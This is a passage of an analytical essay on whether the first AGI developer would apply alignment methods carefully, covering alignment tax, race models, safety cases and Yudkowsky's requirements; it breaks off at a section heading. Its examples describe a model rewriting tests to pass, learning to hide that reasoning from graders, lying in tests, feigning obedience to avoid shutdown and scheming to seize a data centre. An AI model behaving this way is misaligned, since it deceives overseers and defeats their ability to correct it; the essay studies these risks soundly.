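# Would the first developer of AGI be careful? Alignment methods and organisational competence

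## What it would take for the first AGI developer to be careful

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers have proposed many methods for training and testing such a system so that it does what its developers want. These methods help only if the company that builds AGI first uses them correctly. Whether it would do so depends on what its leaders believe, how much time and money they have, how close their rivals are, and how reliably the organisation does difficult technical work under pressure.

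The first developer matters most because it will have the least experience. Nobody will have tried the alignment methods on such a capable system, and a mistake could be hard to reverse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the worst case, in which a system with goals at odds with human values learns to seek power and resources, because these help with most goals, and becomes able to disempower humanity. It would then be too late for the second developer to be careful. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, but the first developer's conduct matters to anyone who gives it more than a negligible chance.

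### AGI, alignment, tax and lead

Definitions of AGI differ, and the differences have begun to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a higher bar than the definition above, requiring AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). Two months later, the research institute Epoch AI tested six newer and older models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the results are evidence against the view that AGI had already arrived.

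Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Building an aligned system may take more time or money than building an unaligned one, or make the system perform worse. This difference is called the alignment tax. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of keeping an AI system's reasoning legible to humans in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). If models work better when they reason in a form that nobody can read, a developer that insists on readable reasoning will have a weaker product than competitors that don't. Nobody yet knows how large this tax will be for AGI. Developers cannot simply choose its size, though research may lower it.

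A developer's lead is its distance from the next developer, in months or in capability. The lead limits how much alignment tax the developer can accept without losing first place. If alignment work delays it by four months, a developer with a six-month lead will still finish first. One with a two-month lead will finish second, unless its rival accepts the tax too. Real leads are harder to measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

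As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS, reports that Anthropic had taken first place from Google only that month.

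### What careful methods look like

Much of the practical worry about alignment concerns reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The grader can be an ordinary program or another AI model. A task, its tools and its scoring rule make up an RL environment. Developers also use RL to teach models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought.

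Suppose a model is being trained to repair a faulty program, and it earns a point for each of ten tests that passes. In one attempt it fixes the fault, and in another it rewrites the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. Both attempts earn ten points, so training strengthens both behaviours, though the developer wanted only the first. The clearest sign of the difference may be a line in the model's chain of thought such as "I can't find the fault, so I'll change the tests". Monitorability is researchers' term for how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing and why.

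Something like this may already affect products. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user meant. That is one observer's impression, but it is the kind of fault this training would produce.

The example shows why a careful developer would keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. A grader that read the reasoning could take points off for the tell-tale line. The developer would hope this teaches the model to leave the tests alone, but the model might instead learn to change them without writing the line. The fault would then remain, and the developer would have lost its warning. It is safer to score only what the model does, and to have separate monitors read the reasoning without affecting the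 score. A developer can still expose the reasoning to graders by accident, as OpenAI did in some of its training. The safety research group Redwood Research examines that case in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

A developer can also keep some of its tests out of training. Makers of capability rankings routinely do this. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers. Safety tests need the same protection. Suppose a developer finds that a model lies in three of a hundred test situations, and trains it on those hundred until the lies stop. Testing it on the same hundred can't show whether the model has become honest or has only learned how to behave in those situations. The developer needs another hundred that it has never trained on. If the model fails any of these, the developer must resist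 the quick fix of training on them, or else write new ones.

The third method is to stop when the evidence is bad, and for this researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe; control measures would prevent it from doing so; the system is trustworthy although it could do harm; or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. In its sketches of such cases, Anthropic concedes that a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach and asks for a clear, checkable argument, ideally with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Under such a rule, the developer stops when it cannot make the argument, even if nobody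 has shown that the system is dangerous. It would therefore have to stop more often than under a rule that required proof of danger, because ambiguous evidence will be much more common than proof.

Careful alignment methods are the training, testing and stopping rules that a developer's best safety evidence justifies, applied even when they slow development or reduce performance. These rules will change as the evidence changes. Following them does not guarantee a good outcome, and a careless developer may still avoid harm by luck.

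### Four conditions

For the first AGI developer to apply such methods successfully, four things have to be true:

1. The people who make its decisions believe that the danger is real.
2. They are willing to pay the alignment tax.
3. They have the time and the resources to pay it.
4. The organisation carries out the methods without serious error.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction, contains a forerunner of this list. Its catalogue of dangerous scenarios has separate entries for unrecognised misalignment, voluntary deployment of a misaligned system, unsafe development races and involuntary deployment. These correspond roughly to failures of the four conditions, in that order.

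The first two conditions mostly concern whether a developer wants to be careful, and the last two whether it is able to be. A developer can believe that AGI is risky without being willing to sacrifice much for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that many people who favour racing to AGI grant that building it carries substantial risks, and they describe racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. A chief executive's public warnings are therefore decent evidence of belief in the risks, but rather weak evidence of willingness to give up competitive advantage to reduce them.

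The third condition can also work against the second. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve at Anthropic, points out that a company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. A company that runs short of computing power, or misses an important technical change, loses access to the models it needs to study. Spending on capability is therefore partly a way to stay able to do safety research, and a developer that accepts the tax too readily may fall behind and no longer be the one whose care matters. The same reasoning is also a convenient excuse for never accepting the tax, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a developer is using it as an excuse or has a real need to keep up.

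The fourth condition depends on organisational competence, which is an organisation's ability to notice what must be done, decide to do it and do it without serious error. An error is serious if it makes the system dangerous or spoils the evidence that the developer would have used to discover the danger. Accidentally grading chains of thought may be an error of the second kind, because it could make the model's reasoning less informative.

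Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has a 0.8 probability of holding. If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A developer that is fairly likely to meet each condition is therefore more likely than not to fail at least one.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because general competence might drive all four conditions. An organisation that is good at noticing problems and acting on them may be better placed to see the danger, plan for the cost, build up a lead and avoid blunders. In the extreme case, where a single cause determines all four conditions, they hold or fail together and the joint probability is 0.8. This is the maximum, because the four conditions cannot all hold more often than any one of them does. The conditions might also make each other less likely, as willingness and resources can. The table keeps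 the probability of each condition at 0.8 and varies only how the conditions are related.

| Relation between the four conditions | Probability that all hold |
|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 0.20 |
| All four are independent | 0.41 |
| Half of developers are strong (0.95 on each condition), half are weak (0.65 on each) | 0.50 |
| Belief and willingness stand or fall together, the other two are independent | 0.51 |
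| One cause decides all four | 0.80 |

A moderate common cause raises the overall probability to only a half, even though the strong developers in the third row do far better than the weak ones. If each 0.8 is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones already hold, the product of 0.41 is exact, and a common cause changes nothing because the estimates already include it. For independent conditions to hold together with probability 0.9, each would need a probability of about 0.97.

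### How careful is careful enough

The conditions do not settle how much care AGI will need. Carlsmith approaches this question by placing AI systems on a single rough scale of capability and marking two points for each developer. The first is the capability frontier, the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The second is the top of the safety range, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

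Three abilities help with this. Safety progress extends the safe range or makes it easier to stay inside. Risk evaluation tracks where the safe range and the frontier lie, and forecasts where the next step will lead. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or change course when the next step would go too far. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight to find it, and they must be able to stand still until the way is clear.

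On this picture, a developer is careful enough if its frontier stays inside its safety range all the way to AGI, by a standard of acceptable risk fixed in advance. A developer that sets the standard after seeing the results can always pass. But the developer has only an estimate of its safety range. Suppose its best system is at 60 on some scale of capability and its next training run should reach 68. Its researchers think they could handle a system at 70, but they could be wrong by ten points in either direction. Their best guess puts the planned system inside the range, but it could easily be outside. A careful developer would wait until it had either narrowed the estimate or extended the range, and both would use up some of its lead.

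The four conditions fit this picture fairly well. Belief in the danger depends on risk evaluation and on leaders who listen to it. Restraint takes willingness and usually some lead over competitors, while safety progress takes staff and computing power. A blunder in any of this work can put the frontier outside the safety range without anyone noticing. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a developer able to build a system safely can still choose to build it unsafely, so a wide safety range does not by itself make a developer careful.

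How much care is enough also depends on facts that no developer controls, such as which kinds of training lead a model to scheme against its developers, or which scoring errors lead to which faults in behaviour. Carlsmith calls these facts the problem profile. If the technical problem is easy, the range may lie well above the frontier, and an ordinary, somewhat sloppy company may come through unharmed. If it is hard, even a developer that meets all four conditions may be unable to extend the range as far as AGI in the time it has. The careful course is then to stop short and forgo some of the benefits, which Carlsmith still counts as avoiding failure, though a rival with a lower standard may carry on.

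## Arguments for and against expecting care

Long before any company was close to AGI, people argued about how careful the first developer would be, reasoning from incentives and from what people and organisations are generally good at. These arguments can't settle the question, but they show which facts it depends on. Most concern only one or two of the four conditions.

### Self-interest

The simplest reason to expect care is that developers would share in any disaster:

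1. An AGI that escaped control could kill or disempower everyone, including the people who built it.
2. People take serious precautions against their own deaths.
3. Therefore developers will take serious precautions when they build AGI.

Even people who know about the danger may not be careful. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that the harm may come decades after the decision that caused it, and that people usually care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. Someone who expects others to use dangerous systems anyway may also see little point in avoiding them.

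Suppose a year of extra safety work would cut the probability of a disaster that kills everyone from 5% to 4%, but carry a 30% chance of losing first place. A founder who values first place at a twentieth of her own life would lose 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 lives in expectation by waiting and gain only 0.01. She therefore has a selfish reason to skip the year, even though the same reduction in risk would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation. The benefit to everyone is smaller if a rival would take her place with a system that still carries the 5% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which firms race for AGI when the market is large enough, even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

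The founder would decide differently if she thought the year would cut the risk from 50% to 40%, because she would then gain 0.1 lives for the same sacrifice. Self-interest therefore leads people to make large sacrifices for safety mainly when they already think the risk is high, and such people are probably less likely to found an AGI company. It gives everyone else a reason to take easy precautions.

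### Customers and the public

Companies also need customers, and customers don't want a system that ignores their instructions. If alignment methods make systems follow instructions, competition should put companies that neglect those methods at a disadvantage. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, claims that this has already happened. His evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to elicit deception, sabotage, flattery and other misbehaviour from a model in realistic conversations. A separate model then scores any misbehaviour. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 while models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress.

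An essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, gives three reasons to expect more care. Top companies would rather have total control of a very powerful model than a model that can mimic humans. A company that works out how its technology functions will improve it faster than one that only scales it up. Companies that fall behind will have to either compete on something else, such as understanding their models better, or campaign for limits on the leader.

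Some optimists add that the public will insist on safety. They argue that nobody would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so a company will have to convince others that its AGI is safe before it can use it. Even a company that cared only about winning would then have to invest heavily in alignment.

Rinehart's evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. He calls xAI "a different story altogether", but xAI faced the same competition as the other developers, so competition alone cannot be sufficient. He also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, praising Petri as the first alignment metric that researchers can "hill-climb on", meaning improve bit by bit. But if developers adjust a model until an auditor finds nothing, the model may have lost all its faults or only those that this auditor can draw out. Rinehart grants that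 the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

The opposing argument is that customers reward the behaviour they can see, but may be unable to see the most dangerous faults. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) gives an example from computer security. It is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long among the most pessimistic groups in the field. Coral, a security expert, points to websites that require capital letters and numbers in every password. Users respond with "Password1!", which is weaker than a phrase of several unrelated words. Yet customers and investors are impressed, because they assume that a company imposing such an inconvenience must care about security.

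An AI company could please its customers by fixing only the faults they can see. A company whose chatbot insults one user in twenty will soon lose customers, but a system that would seize control of a data centre only once it was sure of succeeding would behave like a safe one until then, and sell just as well. Public pressure has the same weakness, because regulators and journalists also judge mostly by what they can see. That pressure may also come too late if a system can do damage while the company is still training it.

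Amber, the other speaker in the dialogue, hopes that careful companies might be faster because they work more cleanly. Coral replies that if two teams have the same tools and people, any fast way of doing something carefully can become an even faster way of doing it carelessly. This is convincing for safety work that customers never notice, but less so for instruction-following, since a carelessly built AI that ignores its users would be a poor product. Customers will therefore probably pay for a good deal of alignment, but the first developer may need more than they will pay for.

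### Understanding and early warnings

Another argument for expecting care is that people who can build AGI must understand AI systems extremely well. People who understand a system can see how it might fail, so the builders should be the first to notice the danger. According to a comment in the LessWrong collection *AI arms race*, development teams also have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world.

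Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a reply to this too. Amber has invested in a project to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. She thinks its head, Mr Topaz, can't be stupid, because he has made significant advances in drone technology. Coral answers that foreseeing how a system will fail seems to be a separate talent from general intelligence or programming ability, since otherwise the Internet would be far more secure.

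Insecure websites are fairly thin evidence that finding one's own errors is a separate talent from building. The sites may be insecure because their owners don't bear the cost of a breach, or because nobody gave the programmers time to do better. If the talent depends mostly on training and incentives, a rich company can buy it. But Coral's argument requires only the weaker claim that skill at building doesn't guarantee skill at finding one's own errors, which is hard to dispute.

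Organisations add errors of their own. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, another LessWrong post, describes an imaginary optimist who is sure that a good team could build a safe aircraft at the first attempt, even in a race. It predicts that the team would develop rivalries, discover some of the work too late to fit it into the plan, and cut corners. A commenter on the more hopeful essay about the "first critical try" cites space probes that failed despite brilliant staff and years of work, in an industry with much stricter engineering norms than AI.

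Perhaps developers will not need so much foresight, because weaker systems will fail first and show them what to fix. Rinehart draws on *Searching for Safety* by Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people often discover what is safe only by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, each correction makes the next one easier, and stopping the search also carries a risk, because people would not gain the knowledge they need to manage later dangers.

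Nate Soares of MIRI is sceptical that developers will use the warnings well. In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (2017), he writes that removing a fault's symptoms is usually much easier than curing its cause. A team with good detectors that keeps removing symptoms will eventually stop getting warnings, but its system may be as dangerous as before. Wildavsky's method works best when mistakes are small enough to survive and the people who made them look for the cause. Early warnings from AI systems will often involve mistakes that small. Whether anyone looks for the cause depends on the company, so developers need competence even if they get warnings.

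### The least careful team may win

Even if most developers were careful, the winner might not be typical. The selection argument has three premises:

1. Safety work takes time.
2. Teams differ in how much of it they do.
3. The team that finishes first builds the first AGI.

It follows that, other things being equal, the first developer will probably have done less safety work than the average team.

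Suppose five teams are equally skilled and would all finish on the same day if they did no safety work. Each adds between 0 and 12 months of it, with every length equally likely. The average is 6 months, but the team that adds the least wins. Five random points divide the 12 months into six gaps with an expected length of 2 months each, so the winner is expected to do 2 months of safety work. The winner does more than 6 months only if all five teams do, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

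Fewer competitors would weaken the effect. The winner's expected safety work is 3 months with three teams and 4 months with two. Bigger differences in skill would also weaken it. Suppose the time each of the five teams needs without safety work also varies at random, independently of how careful the team is. The table shows how the winner's expected safety work changes as that variation grows, with each team's safety work still ranging from 0 to 12 months.

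| Range of building times without safety work | Expected safety work by the first to finish |
|---|---|
| All teams equally fast | 2.0 months |
| 12 months | 3.1 months |
| 24 months | 4.1 months |
| 48 months | 4.9 months |

In the bottom row, skill varies four times as much as caution, and the winner does almost as much safety work as the average team because skill mainly determines who wins. If the most skilled teams were also the most cautious, the winner could be more careful than average. In late 2026, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked close together in capability. If the race stays that close, the upper rows describe it better.

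The example also fixes each team's caution in advance. Real teams watch each other and adjust, as teams do in the formal race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the first example, the second team finishes 2 months after the winner on average, so the winner could often have done more safety work and still come first. A team that knew it had a large advantage might do that. In a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that a leader with a big enough advantage in capability may be able to choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win. Selection is therefore most worrying when the race is close or when nobody knows who is ahead.

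### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Yudkowsky also asked what the first developer would have to be like to succeed. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, lists six requirements in a document that he wrote in 2017 and that MIRI published almost unedited five years later:

- Trustworthy command: the people in charge deserve the power that AGI would give them.
- Research closure: the project can keep its discoveries to itself.
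- Strong operational security: outsiders can't steal its work.
- Commitment to the common good: the project aims to benefit humanity as a whole.
- Alignment mindset: the people who make decisions look for the hidden assumptions on which the system's safety depends.
- Requisite resources: the project has the staff, money and computing power that the task needs.

Closure and operational security are on the list largely because they protect the lead. If a project's ideas leak, competitors will soon catch up and the project will lose the time it had for safety. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions for adequacy, though it saw ways some might, according to a summary that Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes beneath Yudkowsky's document. Under the summary's criteria, developers must also be able to explain what each part of their system is computing and why the whole is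 safe. This is a very demanding standard for large neural networks, whose inner workings are mostly opaque.

Alignment mindset is the least familiar requirement. It applies to AI what security experts call security mindset, which Yudkowsky explains in an earlier dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the file where a computer keeps its users' passwords, so he hides the file, encrypts it, and then hides the key. Each step blocks an attack he has imagined, but the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Someone with security mindset asks why the computer needs to store passwords at all. It can store a hash of each password instead, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer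 repeats the calculation and compares the results. The system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example for AGI, in which a system might improve itself overnight while nobody is watching. He would prefer the system to measure its own improvement and suspend itself at a set limit until a person has checked the change. The developer then wouldn't have to rely on an argument that the system won't improve quickly enough to be dangerous before morning. If the measurement and the suspension worked, the design would be safe however fast the system improved.

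His two dialogues suggest several levels of this mindset, with Mr Topaz at the bottom. When Amber worries that someone might trick his drones into handing out money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do that. He imagines the system working as he intends. He does worry that a competitor will build trading drones first and misuse them, but Coral considers this completely different from fearing that one's own system will misbehave. The same distinction applies to AI executives who warn mainly about what their rivals would do with AGI.

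A leader with ordinary paranoia ranks one level higher, since he at least thinks of attacks and blocks them. A project with an adviser who has real security mindset does better still, but Coral thinks even this is hopeless for a new kind of critical system, because the adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution and would soon run out of political capital. For a secure operating system, she wants three experienced security professionals with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

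People with security mindset may be hard to find. Coral compares the problem to design, where most chief executives can't just hire another Steve Jobs because they lack the taste to tell who has good taste. She worries that people without security mindset also can't recognise who has it, and will hire someone who looks sober and talks a lot about risk. If she is right, a company can sincerely want to be careful, spend heavily on safety and still put the wrong people in charge of it.

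Coral probably overstates the difficulty of recognising security talent. A company can offer a reward for breaking its system and see who wins. It can also ask respected experts whom they respect, and Coral recommends something like this when she suggests a project leader whom the security expert Bruce Schneier would vouch for. But these tests are better at identifying people who can break systems than people who can design secure ones. LessWrong's page on *Security Mindset* describes a secure design as one that rests on few assumptions, each very certain, and gives a meaningful guarantee. It says that building the argument for such a design takes a different mindset from finding holes. A company that hires the people best at breaking its models may therefore still lack anyone who can design a secure one.

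### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky thinks that partly meeting these requirements may barely improve a company's chances. In the drone dialogue, Coral assumes that help multiplies a project's odds of success instead of adding percentage points to its probability. If Mr Topaz's odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against success, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. His probability of success would then rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, and both figures round to 0.0%.

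A fivefold improvement in the odds raises a 1% chance of success to only 5%, but it raises a 15% chance to 47% and a 50% chance to 83%. The probability of success follows the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by five always adds the same amount to x, but the effect on p varies because the curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral concludes that it can make sense to help a project with a 15% chance, but that people should give up on one like Mr Topaz's. She adds that pressure from a competitor could cut his chance by a factor of ten without making any visible difference.

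The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on a project's starting odds and on whether more improvements will follow. The million-to-one figure comes from a fictional conversation about drones. Nine successive fivefold improvements would give even Mr Topaz a better than 50% chance, although each of the first few would look worthless on its own. Coral expects no such series, because Mr Topaz resents the first piece of advice. A company that keeps learning from its mistakes could climb the curve, if it has enough time and its mistakes are survivable.

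### Can developers correct AGI step by step?

Many alignment researchers expect developers to have that chance. In one version of this view, from the LessWrong post on MIRI's communications, developers will probably aim for an AGI that follows instructions, which is much easier than building one that acts on humanity's values for all time. While the system is around human level, developers can shut it down, ask it what it would do in various situations, correct it, and use its help to align the next version.

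A chance to retry failed steps could make success much more likely. Suppose the way to AGI has ten steps, and a developer has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the developer can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, the figure rises to about 98%. An ordinary organisation could then succeed without Yudkowsky's rare talents, as long as it notices its failures and uses the second attempt.

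But the second attempt may not be independent of the first. The post assumes that the developers can still shut the system down after a mistake because it follows instructions. If the mistake was that it only seemed to follow them, the developers may be unable to shut it down and try again. A reply to the post argues that an AGI that can give real help with alignment is already about as creative as a human, and that the process that produced it may quickly produce something much smarter. The post answers that systems based on neural networks will improve slowly. The whole approach depends on this, and a company may not know whether it is true until its system is well past human level.

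People also dispute whether computer security is a good model for AI. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. In MIRI's hypothetical example, 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Random inputs would never hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker might find one. Yudkowsky argues that any process that searches hard for unusual outcomes can find such rare failures, even without an attacker. Quintin Pope doubts that AI systems search in the way Yudkowsky fears. According to a commenter's summary of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope thinks these systems make predictions without having prediction as a goal, so they won't try to make the world easier to predict.

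Pope's point is plausible for models that only learn to predict text. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can reward tricks the developer never thought of, such as rewriting the tests, even if the model is not adversarial. A developer that uses a lot of reinforcement learning therefore needs some of a security expert's habits, even if most other faults in its models are ordinary bugs that it can fix as they appear.

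Pessimists disagree about how much of the danger comes from organisations. The post on MIRI's communications concludes that MIRI's pessimism rests heavily on the weaknesses of people and societies, and that humanity might well fail even if alignment were fairly easy. But when Yudkowsky was asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he chose technical ones. He thought that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop someone else from building a deadly AGI three months to two years later. If he is right, his six requirements are necessary for a good outcome but far from sufficient.

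### How a team can use up its lead

A lead should at least give a willing developer time for safety work, but the lead may have to be long. For a new kind of system, Coral expects careful development to take at least 50% longer than careless development or two years longer, whichever is less. If a careless team needed two years to build AGI, an equally skilled careful team would need at least three, so it would have to start at least a year earlier to finish at the same time. She calls even this estimate very optimistic.

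Soares imagines a team that has a promising AGI and could make it recursively self-improving (able to make itself ever more capable) within a year if the team ignored the consequences. He lists 17 kinds of discovery that could delay the team by forcing it to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system. For example, the team may want an alarm that goes off when the system has a certain kind of thought, but find that the system's thoughts are scattered across many parts that nobody designed for monitoring. Or the team may try to stop the system from thinking about ways to deceive people, and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. If the plan involves releasing the system among hostile people, the team may discover that the system is very easy to trick and need many months to harden it.

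Soares's concern here is with faults that developers have already noticed. He expects repairs to take months, because changing one part of a complicated system tends to break others. He compares this to adding a feature to Twitter, which is far harder than adding it to a simple copy that someone wrote in an afternoon. Safety methods that researchers have tested only on small models may be similarly hard to fit into a fledgling AGI.

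Even if each problem is fairly unlikely, together they could use up a developer's lead. If each of the 17 had a 20% chance of occurring and delayed the project by three months, the expected delay would be 17 × 0.2 × 3, or about 10 months. These numbers are only illustrative. Several of Soares's problems overlap, and a large company could work on some of them at the same time. But Soares later stressed that his list covers only a narrow range of what could go wrong, and he came to think it made the problem look too tractable. He now expects a team to glimpse alarming thoughts in an opaque system and have no idea how to change them, in which case even a long lead would not be enough.

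A developer can also overestimate its lead if a rival has kept its best model secret or stolen the developer's methods. If the developer then discovers a serious fault, it would probably lose first place by repairing it properly, whereas removing only the symptoms would take a week and stop the alarms just as well.

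## Models of the race and an experiment that tested one

A developer that finds a fault in its system has to decide how long it can delay, which depends on what its rivals would do in the meantime. Economists and other theorists have studied this choice with formal models. The models show when a developer would benefit from taking care, and how much difference a lead, a bigger budget or better information would make, but they can't predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

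### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model that later papers on AI races still cite. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AGI. That system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Complete safety lowers a team's score by as much as losing one unit of capability would, so its alignment tax is 1.

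Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds AGI as long as it is safe. If e is 1, a rival's safe AGI is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the follower is behind by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The most it can get by undercutting is therefore just under s − D, since its payoff from winning equals its probability of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Undercutting pays only if

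s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of D/e without provoking the follower, up to the maximum of 1:

s = min(1, D/e)

This is the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams with full information. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. If a leader that was 0.3 ahead kept its safety level at 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth about 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower would cut its precautions and win.

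The formula makes enmity as important as the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives complete safety if e is 0.1, but a safety level of only 0.1 if e is 1. The e in the derivation is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader. A leader can therefore take more care if its rival would be fairly content to see it win, whatever the leader thinks of the rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

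This model covers two of the four conditions for a careful first developer: willingness to accept the alignment tax and enough time to do so. If a leader with a safety level of 0.2 is ahead by only 0.1, raising its safety would let a rival with even fewer precautions finish first, so choosing 0.2 is not necessarily reckless.

### What the teams know about each other

The derivation assumes that the leader can see exactly how far ahead it is. If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses

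s = x/(en − e + 1),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The lead has dropped out of the formula. Suppose there are two teams, e is 0.5 and the leader has a capability of 0.9. It chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 whether its rival is at 0.6 or at 0.8. With full information, it would still choose 0.6 against the weaker rival, but only 0.2 against the stronger one.

The paper also considers teams that don't know their own capability. In 2013 the three researchers thought this was close to the real situation, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. The table applies the paper's formulas with e = 0.5. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. With a higher maximum, the outcome of the race depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

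| What each team knows | Two teams, maximum 1 | Five teams, maximum 1 | Two teams, maximum 3 | Five teams, maximum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 16% | 33% |

*Probability that the first AGI causes a disaster*

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell when a small cut in safety would be decisive has less reason to make one. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a disaster is likely only if even the strongest team is weak. When they know everyone's capability, the danger comes when the second-best team is close behind the best, which remains fairly common even when skill matters a lot. Private knowledge is therefore more dangerous than public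 knowledge when the maximum is 1, and less dangerous when it is 3.

More teams usually mean more danger, as in the selection argument, although here every team adjusts its caution to the others. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If the maximum capability is 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

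Leading developers in late 2026 know a good deal about each other's released models, which anyone can test, but much less about unreleased ones, so their situation is somewhere between private and full information. If their true capabilities are as close as their public scores, the race model implies that learning the exact gap would make the leader less careful.

This result depends partly on the extreme assumption that the smallest advantage always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, and varies how much a small advantage in performance raises a state's probability of victory. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when this effect is large. A company that could come second and still have a good business should therefore feel less pressure than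 the formula s = D/e suggests. If the first AGI takes the whole market, the formula is more accurate.

### Richer firms and more of them

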